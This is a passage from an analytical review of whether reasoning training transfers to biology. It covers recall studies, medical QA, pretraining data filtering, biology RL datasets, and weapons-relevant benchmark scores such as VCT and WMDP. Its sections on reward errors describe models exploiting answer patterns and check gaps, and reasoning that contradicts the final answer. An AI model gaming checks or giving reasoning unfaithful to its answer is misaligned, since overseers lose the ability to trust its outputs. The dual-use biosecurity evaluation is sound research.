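The first experiment added the instruction to "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. Reasoning without this instruction had raised the TriviaQA score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, from 45.2% to 60.1%, and adding the instruction raised it to 61.2%. Across the four models and two factual tests, the instruction raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

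Ma and Hewitt contrast this with mathematics, where they say the instruction didn't help. It slightly lowered three models' scores on the MATH test, but it raised GPT-5.2's from 90.4% to 91.6%. Only one gain in recall was larger than that, GPT-OSS-20B's 1.3 points on Natural Questions. The instruction's effects are therefore weak evidence that mathematics training improves recall less than it improves mathematics.

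Further training provides stronger evidence. Ma and Hewitt applied RLVR to GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions, this time with a chain of thought. The model's score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA, and by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, 2.1 on HotpotQA (whose questions combine several facts), and 0.6 on SimpleQA. The smaller gains on the other tests are more informative, because training on TriviaQA could have taught the model some facts needed for TriviaQA's own test questions.

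Answer format can easily inflate a result. In Ma and Hewitt's experiment, the TriviaQA score rose from 36.5% to 63.6% after training when answers had to match the reference exactly. That 27-point gain is nearly three times the gain under the more lenient measure, which accepts any response containing the reference answer. Much of the difference must come from the model learning to answer in the expected words.

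The trained model's chains were only a little longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the reasoning. The model often just stated the right answer sooner. Training seems to have made the facts easier for the model to produce without teaching it a visible method of searching for them.

These results mean that GPT-OSS-20B's original training had not achieved all the gains in recall that RLVR can produce, but they don't show how much it had achieved. Ma and Hewitt also found some transfer in the opposite direction. Training on trivia improved the model's score on MATH, though they don't explain why.

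#### Which tokens mathematics training changes

The difference between tokens that steer reasoning and tokens that state facts may help explain why training on mathematics would do less for recall than training on facts. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLVR should mainly change the tokens where an argument can take different directions, and should leave tokens that state facts close to the original. It tells the two apart by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. In 1,024 answers that a small model wrote to mathematics problems, the most uncertain tokens were mainly words that steer the reasoning, while most of the least uncertain were facts or the ends of words.

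The Archer training method allows larger changes at uncertain tokens than at others. It outperformed ordinary GRPO on mathematics and code. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the tokens that changed rank after mathematics training.

But Liu and colleagues did not test factual recall, and entropy is a poor guide to obscure facts, which matter most here. Entropy is low when a model recalls a fact easily. When the model recalls a fact only once in a hundred attempts, entropy may be high at the token where the fact should appear, or it may be low because the model is confident in a wrong answer. Mathematics training could therefore leave recall of familiar facts unchanged and still affect recall of obscure ones.

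### Recall and inference in medical questions

The studies of recall used general knowledge. Medical examinations are closer to biology, but their questions mix recall with inference. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, sorted 12,609 questions from 11 biomedical tests into "knowledge-heavy" and "reasoning-heavy" groups. Knowledge-heavy questions are typically short and ask for a fact, while reasoning-heavy questions typically describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment.

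They sorted the questions with PubMedBERT, a small language model pretrained on biomedical text. They fine-tuned it on questions from MedXpertQA, a test whose creators had labelled each question as needing mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning. On 100 held-out questions, the classifier matched 81% of the labels. A medical expert who independently labelled the same questions matched 79%, so there may be little room for improvement.

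By this method, 32.8% of the questions were reasoning-heavy, but the share varied enormously from test to test.

| Test | Questions | Share reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| MedBullets (four options) | 308 | 97.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 68.3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 65.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biomedical) | 147 | 21.8% |
| MMLU (health and biology) | 1,535 | 11.7% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% |
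| GPQA (medical) | 390 | 3.8% |

The overall figure depends heavily on this mix, because MedMCQA supplies a third of the questions. If each of the 11 tests counts equally, the average share is about 41%.

The classifier may also have learned to recognise long patient descriptions more than the need for inference. A rule based only on a question's word count was right 72% of the time. The GPQA figure is particularly suspicious because this subset contains 390 of GPQA's 448 questions, while biology accounts for only about a tenth of GPQA Diamond. If the full test has a similar mix, the subset must contain many chemistry or physics questions. A classifier trained on medical cases could easily mistake a short, difficult calculation for a request for a fact. The split is therefore useful for clinical questions but much less useful for other scientific questions.

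#### How chains of thought affect each group

Thapa and colleagues found that asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason step by step raised its score by 8.5 points on knowledge-heavy questions (from 48.4% to 56.9%) but by only 4.7 points on reasoning-heavy ones (from 36.0% to 40.7%). If a chain of thought mainly helped with inference, the reasoning-heavy questions should have gained more. The result matches what Gekhman and colleagues found with general knowledge and extends it to medical questions.

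The pattern differs for stronger models. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini led GPT-4o by 4.0 points on knowledge-heavy questions (77.0% to 73.0%) and by 10.4 points on reasoning-heavy ones (68.9% to 58.5%). GPT-4o apparently received the same instruction to reason step by step, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning training than a comparison with direct answers would, but the two models may also differ in size and data. Together, the results suggest that writing out a chain of reasoning helps a weak model mostly with recall, and that training a model to reason improves its inference more than its recall.

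Reinforcement learning on medical questions also raised both scores. Thapa and colleagues took a Llama model already trained on worked medical examples and trained it further with GRPO on 7,627 hard, reasoning-heavy questions. Its knowledge-heavy score rose from 60.5% to 63.6%, and its reasoning-heavy score from 47.1% to 49.0%. Training on questions meant to test inference thus improved the knowledge-heavy score at least as much as the reasoning-heavy one. Either better recall or new facts learned from the training questions could explain this.

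#### Recovering from a wrong first guess

If reasoning gains transfer, a model trained to check its work in mathematics should also catch errors in other subjects. Thapa and colleagues tested this by starting a model's answer with a wrong option and an expression of doubt, then letting the model continue. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's overall score fell from 44.4% to 29.3%, and the drop was larger on reasoning-heavy questions.

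Among the larger general models, o4-mini lost almost none of its score and DeepSeek-R1 lost 5%. But GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost only 7%, less than the reasoning models QwQ-32B (8%) and Qwen3-235B (14%). Either reasoning training doesn't reliably teach a model to recover from a wrong start in medicine, or some other difference between these models hides the benefit.

### Scoring facts and reasoning within an answer

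Researchers can examine the chain of thought instead of sorting questions. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) describes a method that divides each chain into steps with GPT-4o and gives the chain two scores.

The Knowledge Index is the share of a reasoning chain's steps whose facts agree with medical textbooks. For each step, GPT-4o turns the fact into a query, retrieves textbook passages and judges whether the step is consistent with them. The index measures only the accuracy of the facts a model writes, so it doesn't show which other facts the model has stored.

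Information gain is supposed to measure how much each step contributes to reaching the answer. A separate model, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, reads the question and the steps so far, and the researchers calculate its perplexity on the correct answer. Perplexity is a measure of surprise that falls as the correct answer becomes more likely. The gain from a step is the fall in perplexity it produces, and the chain's score is the average over its steps. All the intermediate values cancel in that average, which leaves:

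information gain = (perplexity before the first step − perplexity after the last step) ÷ number of steps

If perplexity falls from 5 to 2, the score is 1 when the chain takes three steps and 0.5 when it takes six. A low score may therefore mean that a chain is long-winded, even if it reasons its way to the same conclusion. This matters for the paper's finding that SFT cut information gain by 38.9% on average, because the researchers also found that SFT made models add redundant steps.

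#### A medical test of a model trained on R1's reasoning

The paper used these scores to examine whether general reasoning skill carries over to medicine. The researchers gave the same medical training to two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and tested both on five medical tests. The second model had already been trained on examples from DeepSeek-R1, many of them in mathematics and code.

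| Starting model | Medical training | Accuracy | Knowledge Index | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled | SFT | 38.1% | 56.5 | 2.25 |
| R1-distilled | SFT, then RL | 31.5% | 54.3 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 52.8% | 63.4 | 2.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT, then RL | 60.0% | 64.2 | 2.35 |

After SFT, the R1-distilled model trailed the other model by 14.7 points in accuracy and 6.9 on the Knowledge Index, while their information gain differed by only about 4%. MedMCQA contributes about four-fifths of the average information gain, so that difference is weak evidence about the other four tests. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* concludes that the distilled model's reasoning abilities did not transfer effectively to medicine.

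The comparison is seriously confounded because the distilled model started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, not from the general Qwen2.5-7B. Its weaker medical knowledge may come from that earlier specialisation. Distillation is also a form of SFT, which did more damage than RLVR in Huan and colleagues' experiment. The result suggests that a small model can lose useful knowledge as it becomes good at mathematics, but it isn't a test of RLVR on mathematics.

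Reinforcement learning on medical questions had a better effect on factual accuracy. Without any SFT, it raised the general model's Knowledge Index from 49.7 to 60.2. In one example from the paper, two versions of a model began answering a medical question the same way, but the version without reinforcement learning then gave a false account of how a drug works and chose the wrong answer. The version with reinforcement learning did not make the false claim. Rewarding correct answers may therefore teach a model to avoid the invented facts that Gekhman and colleagues linked to wrong answers. However, the reward came from medical questions, and training on mathematics problems would seldom penalise a false claim about a drug.

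Accuracy also correlated more strongly with the Knowledge Index than with information gain on four of the five tests. These correlations come from only a few versions of two small models, so they can't establish how much facts and inference matter in general. But they are consistent with Thapa and colleagues' finding that most questions in common medical tests rely on knowledge.

### Models pretrained without dual-use biology

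All the evidence so far comes from models that may have stored the relevant facts. Removing those facts from the training data gives a stronger test of how far a model can reason without them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this as a safety measure for open models, which users can modify freely. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, which builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute.

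The experiment used several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, an automatic filter removed documents related to dual-use biology. The strictest version discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a final phase that contained more specialised text. The filter was deliberately broad, so it also removed harmless scientific writing.

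#### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a four-option dual-use test that serves as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on this test, so they used versions that limit guessing. In one, they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another, they hid the options from the model and calculated the probability it assigned to each possible answer separately.

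With the options hidden, the filtered models scored at about chance. The unfiltered model had scored about 50% on the public multiple-choice version. The researchers saw no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology.

The facts were probably absent from the filtered models, not just suppressed as some were in Yang and colleagues' models. The filtered models' scores didn't improve after further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text, and they substantially resisted improvement even with training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. If the models had stored the facts but seldom recalled them, training should have brought them back more easily.

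#### What text in the prompt restored

O'Brien and colleagues then created 1,000 multiple-choice questions from biology paper abstracts. They designed the questions to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well. Filtering had removed stored facts but not the ability to use facts supplied in the prompt.

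The test demands little inference, because the abstract contains the answer. It shows that a filtered model that fails closed-book questions may still answer them when it can search the literature, but not whether it could combine findings from several papers or diagnose a failed experiment. The researchers add that such a model may offer limited uplift to someone who could use the same search tool directly.

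#### Reasoning training after filtering

If reasoning training on mathematics improves biology answers mainly by helping models recall facts, it should help a filtered model much less than an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this. They left out even ordinary instruction tuning because their tests only required the models to answer single questions.

The filtered models and their unfiltered counterparts have been released, so researchers can give both the same mathematics training. A gain only in the unfiltered model would suggest better recall of stored facts. Equal gains would suggest an improvement that doesn't depend on the facts that filtering removed, such as better test-taking or better inference from the general biology that both models had read. Testing the models without showing the answer options would help distinguish test-taking from inference.

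One of the paper's failed experiments shows why that precaution matters. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology to the training text, hoping to lower the filtered models' scores further, but the scores often rose. The false documents should not have supplied correct answers, so the researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Mathematics training might similarly raise a filtered model's score without teaching it any of the missing knowledge.

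The released models may also be too weak for a convincing negative result. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to match the best models of that size. If neither model became much better at mathematics, a flat biology score would not be evidence for or against transfer.

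## Training on biology questions with published answers

Papers and databases already hold the answers to many biology questions, and a program can compare a model's answers with them. Developers can therefore train a model on biology questions directly, without relying on transfer from mathematics or paying for new experiments. Since 2025 several groups have built training sets of this kind with hundreds of thousands of questions.

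### Questions written from research papers

Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026), in *BioAlchemy*, turned 77,700 research papers into about 345,000 questions, most of them multiple-choice. Half the questions came from journals of the American Society for Microbiology. Language models did nearly all the work:

1. Software splits each paper into passages. A language model scores each passage for scientific content, so that reference lists and copyright notices can be dropped.
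2. A language model writes a question from the passage, with one correct option and several plausible wrong ones. The question has to make sense to someone who has never seen the paper.
3. A language model compares the question with the passage and grades it for clarity, accuracy and difficulty.
4. Separate prompts produce open questions. Their answers must be a number, a name or another short item that a program can match.

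The researchers then matched the questions to the topics of current biology. Among biology articles in the PubMed database from 2020 to 2024, 45% concerned computational biology and 36% genetics. In TextbookReasoning, an existing set of questions from university textbooks, computational biology made up less than 1% and botany 16%. Hsu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label each of their own questions with one or more of 21 subfields, and measured the mismatch with PubMed as a total variation distance:

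distance = ½ × sum over subfields of |share of questions − share of articles|

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The full collection had a distance of 0.52. An algorithm repeatedly removed questions from over-represented subfields until the distance fell to 0.21, which left 126,700 questions. The researchers stopped there because labelling errors alone could produce a distance of that size.

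The final model, BioAlchemist-8B, started from Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason. Its training used GRPO, with five answers sampled per question, on a larger set of 150,000 questions that gave rare subfields more weight.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | BioAlchemist-8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (laboratory methods) | 42.7% | 46.2% | +3.5 |
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | 8.4% | 22.3% | +13.9 |
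| Cloning Scenarios (molecular biology) | 5.8% | 15.2% | +9.4 |
| PubMedQA (questions about a supplied abstract) | 69.0% | 68.3% | −0.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology only | 42.6% | 62.1% | +19.5 |
| **Average** | **33.7%** | **42.8%** | **+9.1** |

Hsu and colleagues call this a 9.12% improvement, but the score rose by 9.12 percentage points, which is a 27% improvement over the starting score.

GPQA accounts for 43% of the total gain, and its biology part has only 19 questions. The model went from about eight correct answers to about twelve, an increase of little more than one standard error. The average gain on the other four tests is 6.5 points.

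Part of that gain probably has little to do with biology. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored below 10% on SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios, which is worse than guessing would do even with ten options, so many of its answers must have been unreadable or missing. The tests cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens, and a model that writes long chains of thought can reach that limit before it answers. Training used the same limit, so a model had to finish within it to be rewarded. Even after training, both scores were below the 25% that guessing among four options would give.

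When Hsu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Nemotron-Science-v1, whose questions language models had written without consulting papers, its average reached 39.2%. Training on 50,000 BioAlchemy questions raised the average to 40.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on drawing the questions from papers. They did not train a third copy on mathematics under the same conditions, which would have shown how much of the gain depended on training on biology.

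### Questions computed from measurements

Laboratory databases can supply answers without a language model to interpret a paper. For *OwkinZero*, Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues (2025) built eight datasets with over 300,000 question-answer pairs about drug discovery. A typical question asks whether a gene is more active in a certain cancer or in the healthy tissue beside it, and software works out the answer from patient samples. Other answers come from drug-treated cells, database annotations or, in one dataset, a program that estimates how well a drug could bind to a site on a protein. Training mainly rewards the model for choosing the right option. The training questions exclude the gene-cancer pairs, drugs or drug targets in the test questions.

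Before training, most models did no better than chance on most of the datasets. On questions about tumour and healthy tissue, which had two options each, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 50.0% and its chat model GPT-4o scored 49.6%. Bigaud and colleagues suggest that reasoning patterns from mathematics and code do not transfer directly to biology. The scores fit this explanation, but even a model that reasons well may lack the information to answer a question about an obscure gene. Even after training on thousands of such questions, the best model reached only 61.6%.

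Training on a mixture of seven datasets raised Qwen3-8B's average over all eight from 60.3% to 76.8%, and Qwen3-32B's from 60.2% to 78.4%.

#### Transfer between biology tasks

Bigaud and colleagues also trained seven specialist models, each on a single dataset, and report that these consistently beat the original model, Qwen3-8B, on tasks they had not been trained on. Their scores are much less favourable. In 49 comparisons, covering seven unseen datasets for each specialist, the specialists did better than the original model in 29 and worse in 19, and the average change was only 0.1 points. Individual changes ranged from a gain of 20 points to a loss of 18.

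Both models trained on the mixture got worse at the binding-site questions, the only task they had not seen in training. The smaller model fell from 70.0% to 55.5%, close to chance, and the larger one from 78.3% to 71.9%. If training on seven kinds of biology question can make a model worse at an eighth, there is little reason to expect training on algebra to help uniformly across biology.

The largest gain also needs some caution. A specialist trained on drug effects improved by 20 points at telling which of two genes is unusually active or inactive in a part of a tumour. That test has only 81 questions, and the mixture models scored over 99% on it and 98% or more on the drug-effect questions. Biological measurements are rarely so predictable. The way the researchers chose the wrong options may have left a pattern that a model could exploit in both datasets, such as one gene being better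 known than the other.

#### A public atlas as a source of rewards

*PertMind* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases its training rewards on Tahoe-100M, a public atlas of how drugs change gene activity in about 100 million cells. Each question names a drug, a cell type and a gene, and the model predicts whether the gene's activity goes up, goes down or stays the same. A gene counts as changed if its activity moves by a factor of about 1.5 and the change is statistically significant.

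A correct prediction earns 1 point. The model can earn up to 0.15 more for predicting how groups of related genes respond, and 0.05 for the right format. A wrong prediction can therefore earn at most 0.20, so the smaller rewards can't outweigh the main one.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on five cell lines absent from its training data. It performed about as well as a system built on Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the prompt could include the measured effect of the same drug on the same gene in another cell line, which made the test easier than it sounds.

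Their experiment has a control that most of the others lack. When they shuffled the answers about groups of genes, so that the reward no longer matched the biology, the model did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. Practice with the format can't explain that difference. The trained model also came close to a specialised system at the reverse task of identifying which intervention had caused an observed change in a cell, even though it had never practised that task.

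Wu and colleagues found that the original model's samples already included correct answers, but its most likely answer was often wrong. The same was true in the experiments on recall, where reinforcement learning mostly made existing answers more reliable.

### Answers scored against a rubric

Many scientific questions have no single short answer. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, handled these with a judge model. A large language model read about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a US Department of Energy archive and wrote questions about them, each with a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the questions without seeing the documents. A second model, which saw both the document and the rubric, decided how much of each criterion the answer had met:

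reward = weight awarded ÷ total weight

Suppose the question is why a yeast culture has stalled. The rubric gives 4 points for naming alcohol as the cause, 3 for explaining why sugar isn't the problem, and 3 for proposing a measurement to test the diagnosis. An answer that blames the temperature but meets the other two criteria gets 6 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.6. If the reward were simply right or wrong, a group of eight answers that all miss the cause would provide no training signal. Rubric scores still rank those answers, but they also reinforce the wrong answers that meet more of the other criteria.

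On new questions from the same archive, the model's rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Its GPQA Diamond score rose from 24.2% to 32.3%, or from 48 correct answers to 64. The GPQA gain is a little under two standard errors and comes from a single training run. The starting score is about what guessing would give, so better-formatted answers could account for some of the rise. Bhattarai and colleagues do not report biology results separately.

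The rubric score rose by 46 points and the GPQA score by only 8, which suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to this kind of question or to the judge's preferences. The researchers had not yet compared the judge's decisions with human decisions. They note that splitting a grade into criteria averages out a judge's random errors, but not a consistent bias.

Training on scientific documents also raised the model's score on the MATH test by 2.8 points, so gains can evidently transfer from science to mathematics too.

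### Checks by chemistry software

Chemistry has more rules that a program can apply than biology does. For example, software can confirm that a proposed molecule has the required formula without needing a reference answer. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) used such checks to train ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model, on 640,730 problems. For about two-thirds of them, a program applied rules or compared the answer with a known molecule. For most of the others, the reward relied on a predictive model, such as one that estimates solubility. Only about 2.5% were multiple-choice questions with an answer key based on measured properties.

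The researchers trained a second model on the same examples with the chain of thought removed. The model that reasoned did better on most tasks, particularly on proposing a molecule with a given formula. Reasoning had no clear benefit for changing a molecule's solubility or completing a partial molecule.

The language model ether0 reached 70% accuracy at predicting reaction products after 46,000 training examples. Molecular Transformer, a specialised system without general pretraining, had reached 64.1% after nearly 480,000, but stayed below 30% when the researchers retrained it on ether0's smaller set. Ether0's pretraining, which included text about chemistry, probably explains much of this advantage.

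On the measured properties, where training questions were scarce, ether0 scored 50.1% and OpenAI's o1 scored 52.2%. Gains were largest where a program can generate and check unlimited attempts, as Wei's argument about verification predicts.

The project also shows a limit to transfer from general reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 solved less than 1% of the problems in many of these tasks. Most of the tasks require writing a molecule as a string of symbols, and R1's skill in mathematics and code did not make up for its lack of practice in writing them.

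### Errors that the rewards reinforce

Every one of these rewards can be wrong in its own way, and training reinforces whatever it accepts.

| Training | What the reward checks | Where the answer comes from | Errors it could reinforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Match with an option or short answer | A language model's reading of a paper | Misread papers and findings that later prove false |
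| Bigaud and colleagues | Match with an option | Patient and cell data, annotations, a binding-site program | Patterns left by the choice of wrong options |
| Wu and colleagues | Direction of change in gene activity | A public atlas of drug-treated cells | Noise in the measurements and false explanations of correct predictions |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | Share of weighted criteria met | A rubric that a language model wrote from a document | Answers with the expected terms and a wrong conclusion |
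| Narayanan and colleagues | Rules, a prediction or a known answer | Chemistry software, predictive models, databases | Molecules that exploit gaps in the checks |

An error in the answer key has its greatest effect on a model that already answers the question correctly most of the time. If seven of eight sampled answers are correct and one matches the wrong key, GRPO gives the wrong answer an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one −0.38, as the earlier table shows. Random errors in the key partly cancel out over many questions because no general rule predicts them, so a model can end up more accurate than its key. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if a whole field has published the same mistaken result, a model learns that result as fact.

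Narayanan and colleagues found such a gap when their checks accepted answers with undesirable chemical structures on some tasks. They filtered these out and later added a bonus for better molecules. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) describes rewards for molecules whose computed score for resembling a drug passes a threshold. A molecule can pass and still be useless as a medicine, because software calculates the score from the molecule's structure and nobody has tested the molecule itself.

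Rewarding only the answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. The models that Bigaud and colleagues trained on the mixture often argued for one option and then chose the other. FutureHouse, announcing its own model in *ether0*, describes reasoning that mixed languages, invented words and grew more "alien" as training went on. A biologist may learn very little from such reasoning about whether to trust a prediction.

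### Known results and unmeasured claims

Published answers can teach a model patterns as well as individual results. For example, a model can learn which kinds of genes respond to which kinds of drugs, and so predict the results of combinations that nobody has measured.

Researchers can use measurements kept out of training to estimate how often those predictions are right, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. These measurements don't identify which predictions are wrong, so confirming any single prediction still takes an experiment, as with the untested yeast gene earlier.

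Published answers provide a verification signal for training, so the claim that biology lacks one is wrong, or at least out of date, except for new facts, which need experiments. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about 208,000 questions, and BioAlchemy alone has more than that. Hsu and colleagues obtained about 4.4 questions per paper. At that rate, the roughly 210,000 articles they counted under biology in PubMed for 2020 to 2024 would yield over 900,000. A shortage of laboratory results therefore does not limit the supply of questions, though producing good questions is harder than producing many, and the modest gains so far may reflect that.

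### Credit for later gains in biology

DeepSeek-R1's training included science questions, which makes its scores hard to credit to mathematics. This problem is likely to grow. *When Domains Interact* found that training on science questions raises science scores more than training on mathematics does, and Nemotron-Science-v1 has been public since 2025, so any developer can now easily add similar questions. A rise in biology scores between two recent models is evidence of transfer only if the developer discloses which subjects the reinforcement learning covered.

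The biology experiments also do not isolate the effect of biology training. Hsu and colleagues and Bigaud and colleagues started from Qwen3 models that had already learned to reason, and ether0's first training examples were summaries of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Training on mathematics and code may have given these models habits that helped them learn more from biology questions.

Separating the two effects would require four copies of one base model: one with no further training, one trained on mathematics, one on biology and one on both. Suppose mathematics alone added 3 points to a biology score, biology alone added 8, and the two together added 15. The separate gains total 11 points, so the other 4 would come from the combination. None of these groups trained all four copies.

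## Tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons

The fourth premise of the transfer argument is that better reasoning also improves answers about weapons-relevant biology. Three relevant tests have published scores for both models and experts: the biology part of WMDP, ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The test writers left out the most hazardous material, so high scores are only indirect evidence of dangerous ability.

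By September 2026 the best models scored more than twice as high as virologists on VCT, but lower than strong laboratory scientists on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI, which made several of the highest-scoring models, does not list the subjects covered in its reinforcement learning. Its models answer these questions much better than before, but it is unclear whether training on mathematics and code caused the improvement.

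### What the tests ask and how experts did

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or a component of it. Experts score about 60% on WMDP, according to AI Frontiers, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%. Some of o1's score may come from skill at taking tests, since the longest option is often the right one in the biology part.

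Li and colleagues argued in March 2024 that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to reason from separate facts to a working plan. OpenAI released its first reasoning model six months later. If reasoning training transfers to biology, it could supply the reasoning ability they thought high-scoring models might lack.

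ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of practical biology tasks from FutureHouse. Each question describes a published laboratory procedure from general biology with an error added, gives the poor result, and asks how to fix the procedure. On the multiple-choice version, o3 scored 78% and experts averaged 79%.

VCT comes from SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and the team dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The virologists who took the test answered only questions matched to their own specialities and averaged 22.1%.

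#### All-or-nothing scoring

That average looks low partly because each VCT question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false one. With four statements there are 16 possible selections, so a random guess is right about 6% of the time. With ten there are 1,024, so a random guess is right about 0.1% of the time.

The rule also magnifies small differences in accuracy. Suppose that every question had six statements and that a test-taker judged each one correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others:

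score = p⁶

The experts' score of 22.1% would then mean judging 78% of statements correctly, and o3's score of 43.8% would mean judging 87% correctly. The model's score is about twice the experts', but it would get only nine more statements right per hundred. These figures are rough estimates, because real questions vary in length and errors tend to cluster.

A model could therefore score much higher on VCT without learning any virology. If training on mathematics taught it to check each statement separately, and this raised its accuracy per statement from 78% to 87%, its score would double.

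### VCT scores from 2024 to 2026

| Model | Released or tested | Reasoning model | VCT score | Experts outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | No | – | 67% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | – | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | No | 33.6% | 75% |
| o1 | late 2024 | Yes | – | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Yes | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 43.8% | 94% |
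| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | Yes | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Yes | about 54% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes | 55.8% | – |

In SecureBio's April 2026 test, GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken VCT. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the June figure, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the score for GPT-6 Astra. With 322 questions, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so the last three models are too close to rank, but the 12-point rise since o3 is well beyond chance.

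Open models score about as high. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection tested 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of VCT. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, and Reflection's Beam scored 52%. Experts had scored 21.1% on the same questions.

Answer formatting could also have distorted these results. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the marking software would have treated their answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before marking.

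#### General and weapons-relevant biology

SecureBio has built two similar tests, one on routine molecular biology and one on work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 and Beam both led experts by more on the pathogen test. Their lead should have been smaller there if their dual-use knowledge lagged behind their general biology. On the molecular biology test, GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% and Beam scored 48.5%, compared with an expert reference score of 33%. On the pathogen test, they scored 64.7% and 61%, compared with 31% for experts.

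The questions may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to misuse, so the size of the gap means little. Still, these scores don't show progress stopping where biology becomes sensitive. They support the fourth premise as a correlation between subjects. Beam's pretraining text also probably contained the relevant facts, because Reflection filtered out personal data and sexual content but describes filters tailored to individual harms as future work.

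### ProtocolQA and the experts' remaining lead

OpenAI made ProtocolQA harder by converting 108 of its multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. It then gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The 80th percentile of their scores was 54%. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% in early 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September. The standard error is nearly 5 points, so the 2.4-point drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

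Refusals complicate the comparison because OpenAI trains its models to decline some dual-use requests. OpenAI reports one score that counts refusals as wrong and another that counts them as right. If refusals score zero in the first, readers can use both scores to calculate the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

| Test | Questions | Refusals counted as wrong | Answered questions only | Refusals counted as right | Expert reference |
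|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% (80th percentile) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% (80th percentile) |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% (consensus) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

Astra scores below the experts on ProtocolQA regardless of how refusals are counted. On the tacit knowledge test, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, whether Astra outscores the experts depends on how refusals are counted. Astra also refused more often than earlier models on some tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training.

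TroubleshootingBench makes the ProtocolQA result harder to explain. Its questions concern errors in procedures that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that are not available online. A model relying on what it had read about particular procedures should do better on ProtocolQA, which uses published ones. Astra did better on TroubleshootingBench, where it also beat the experts.

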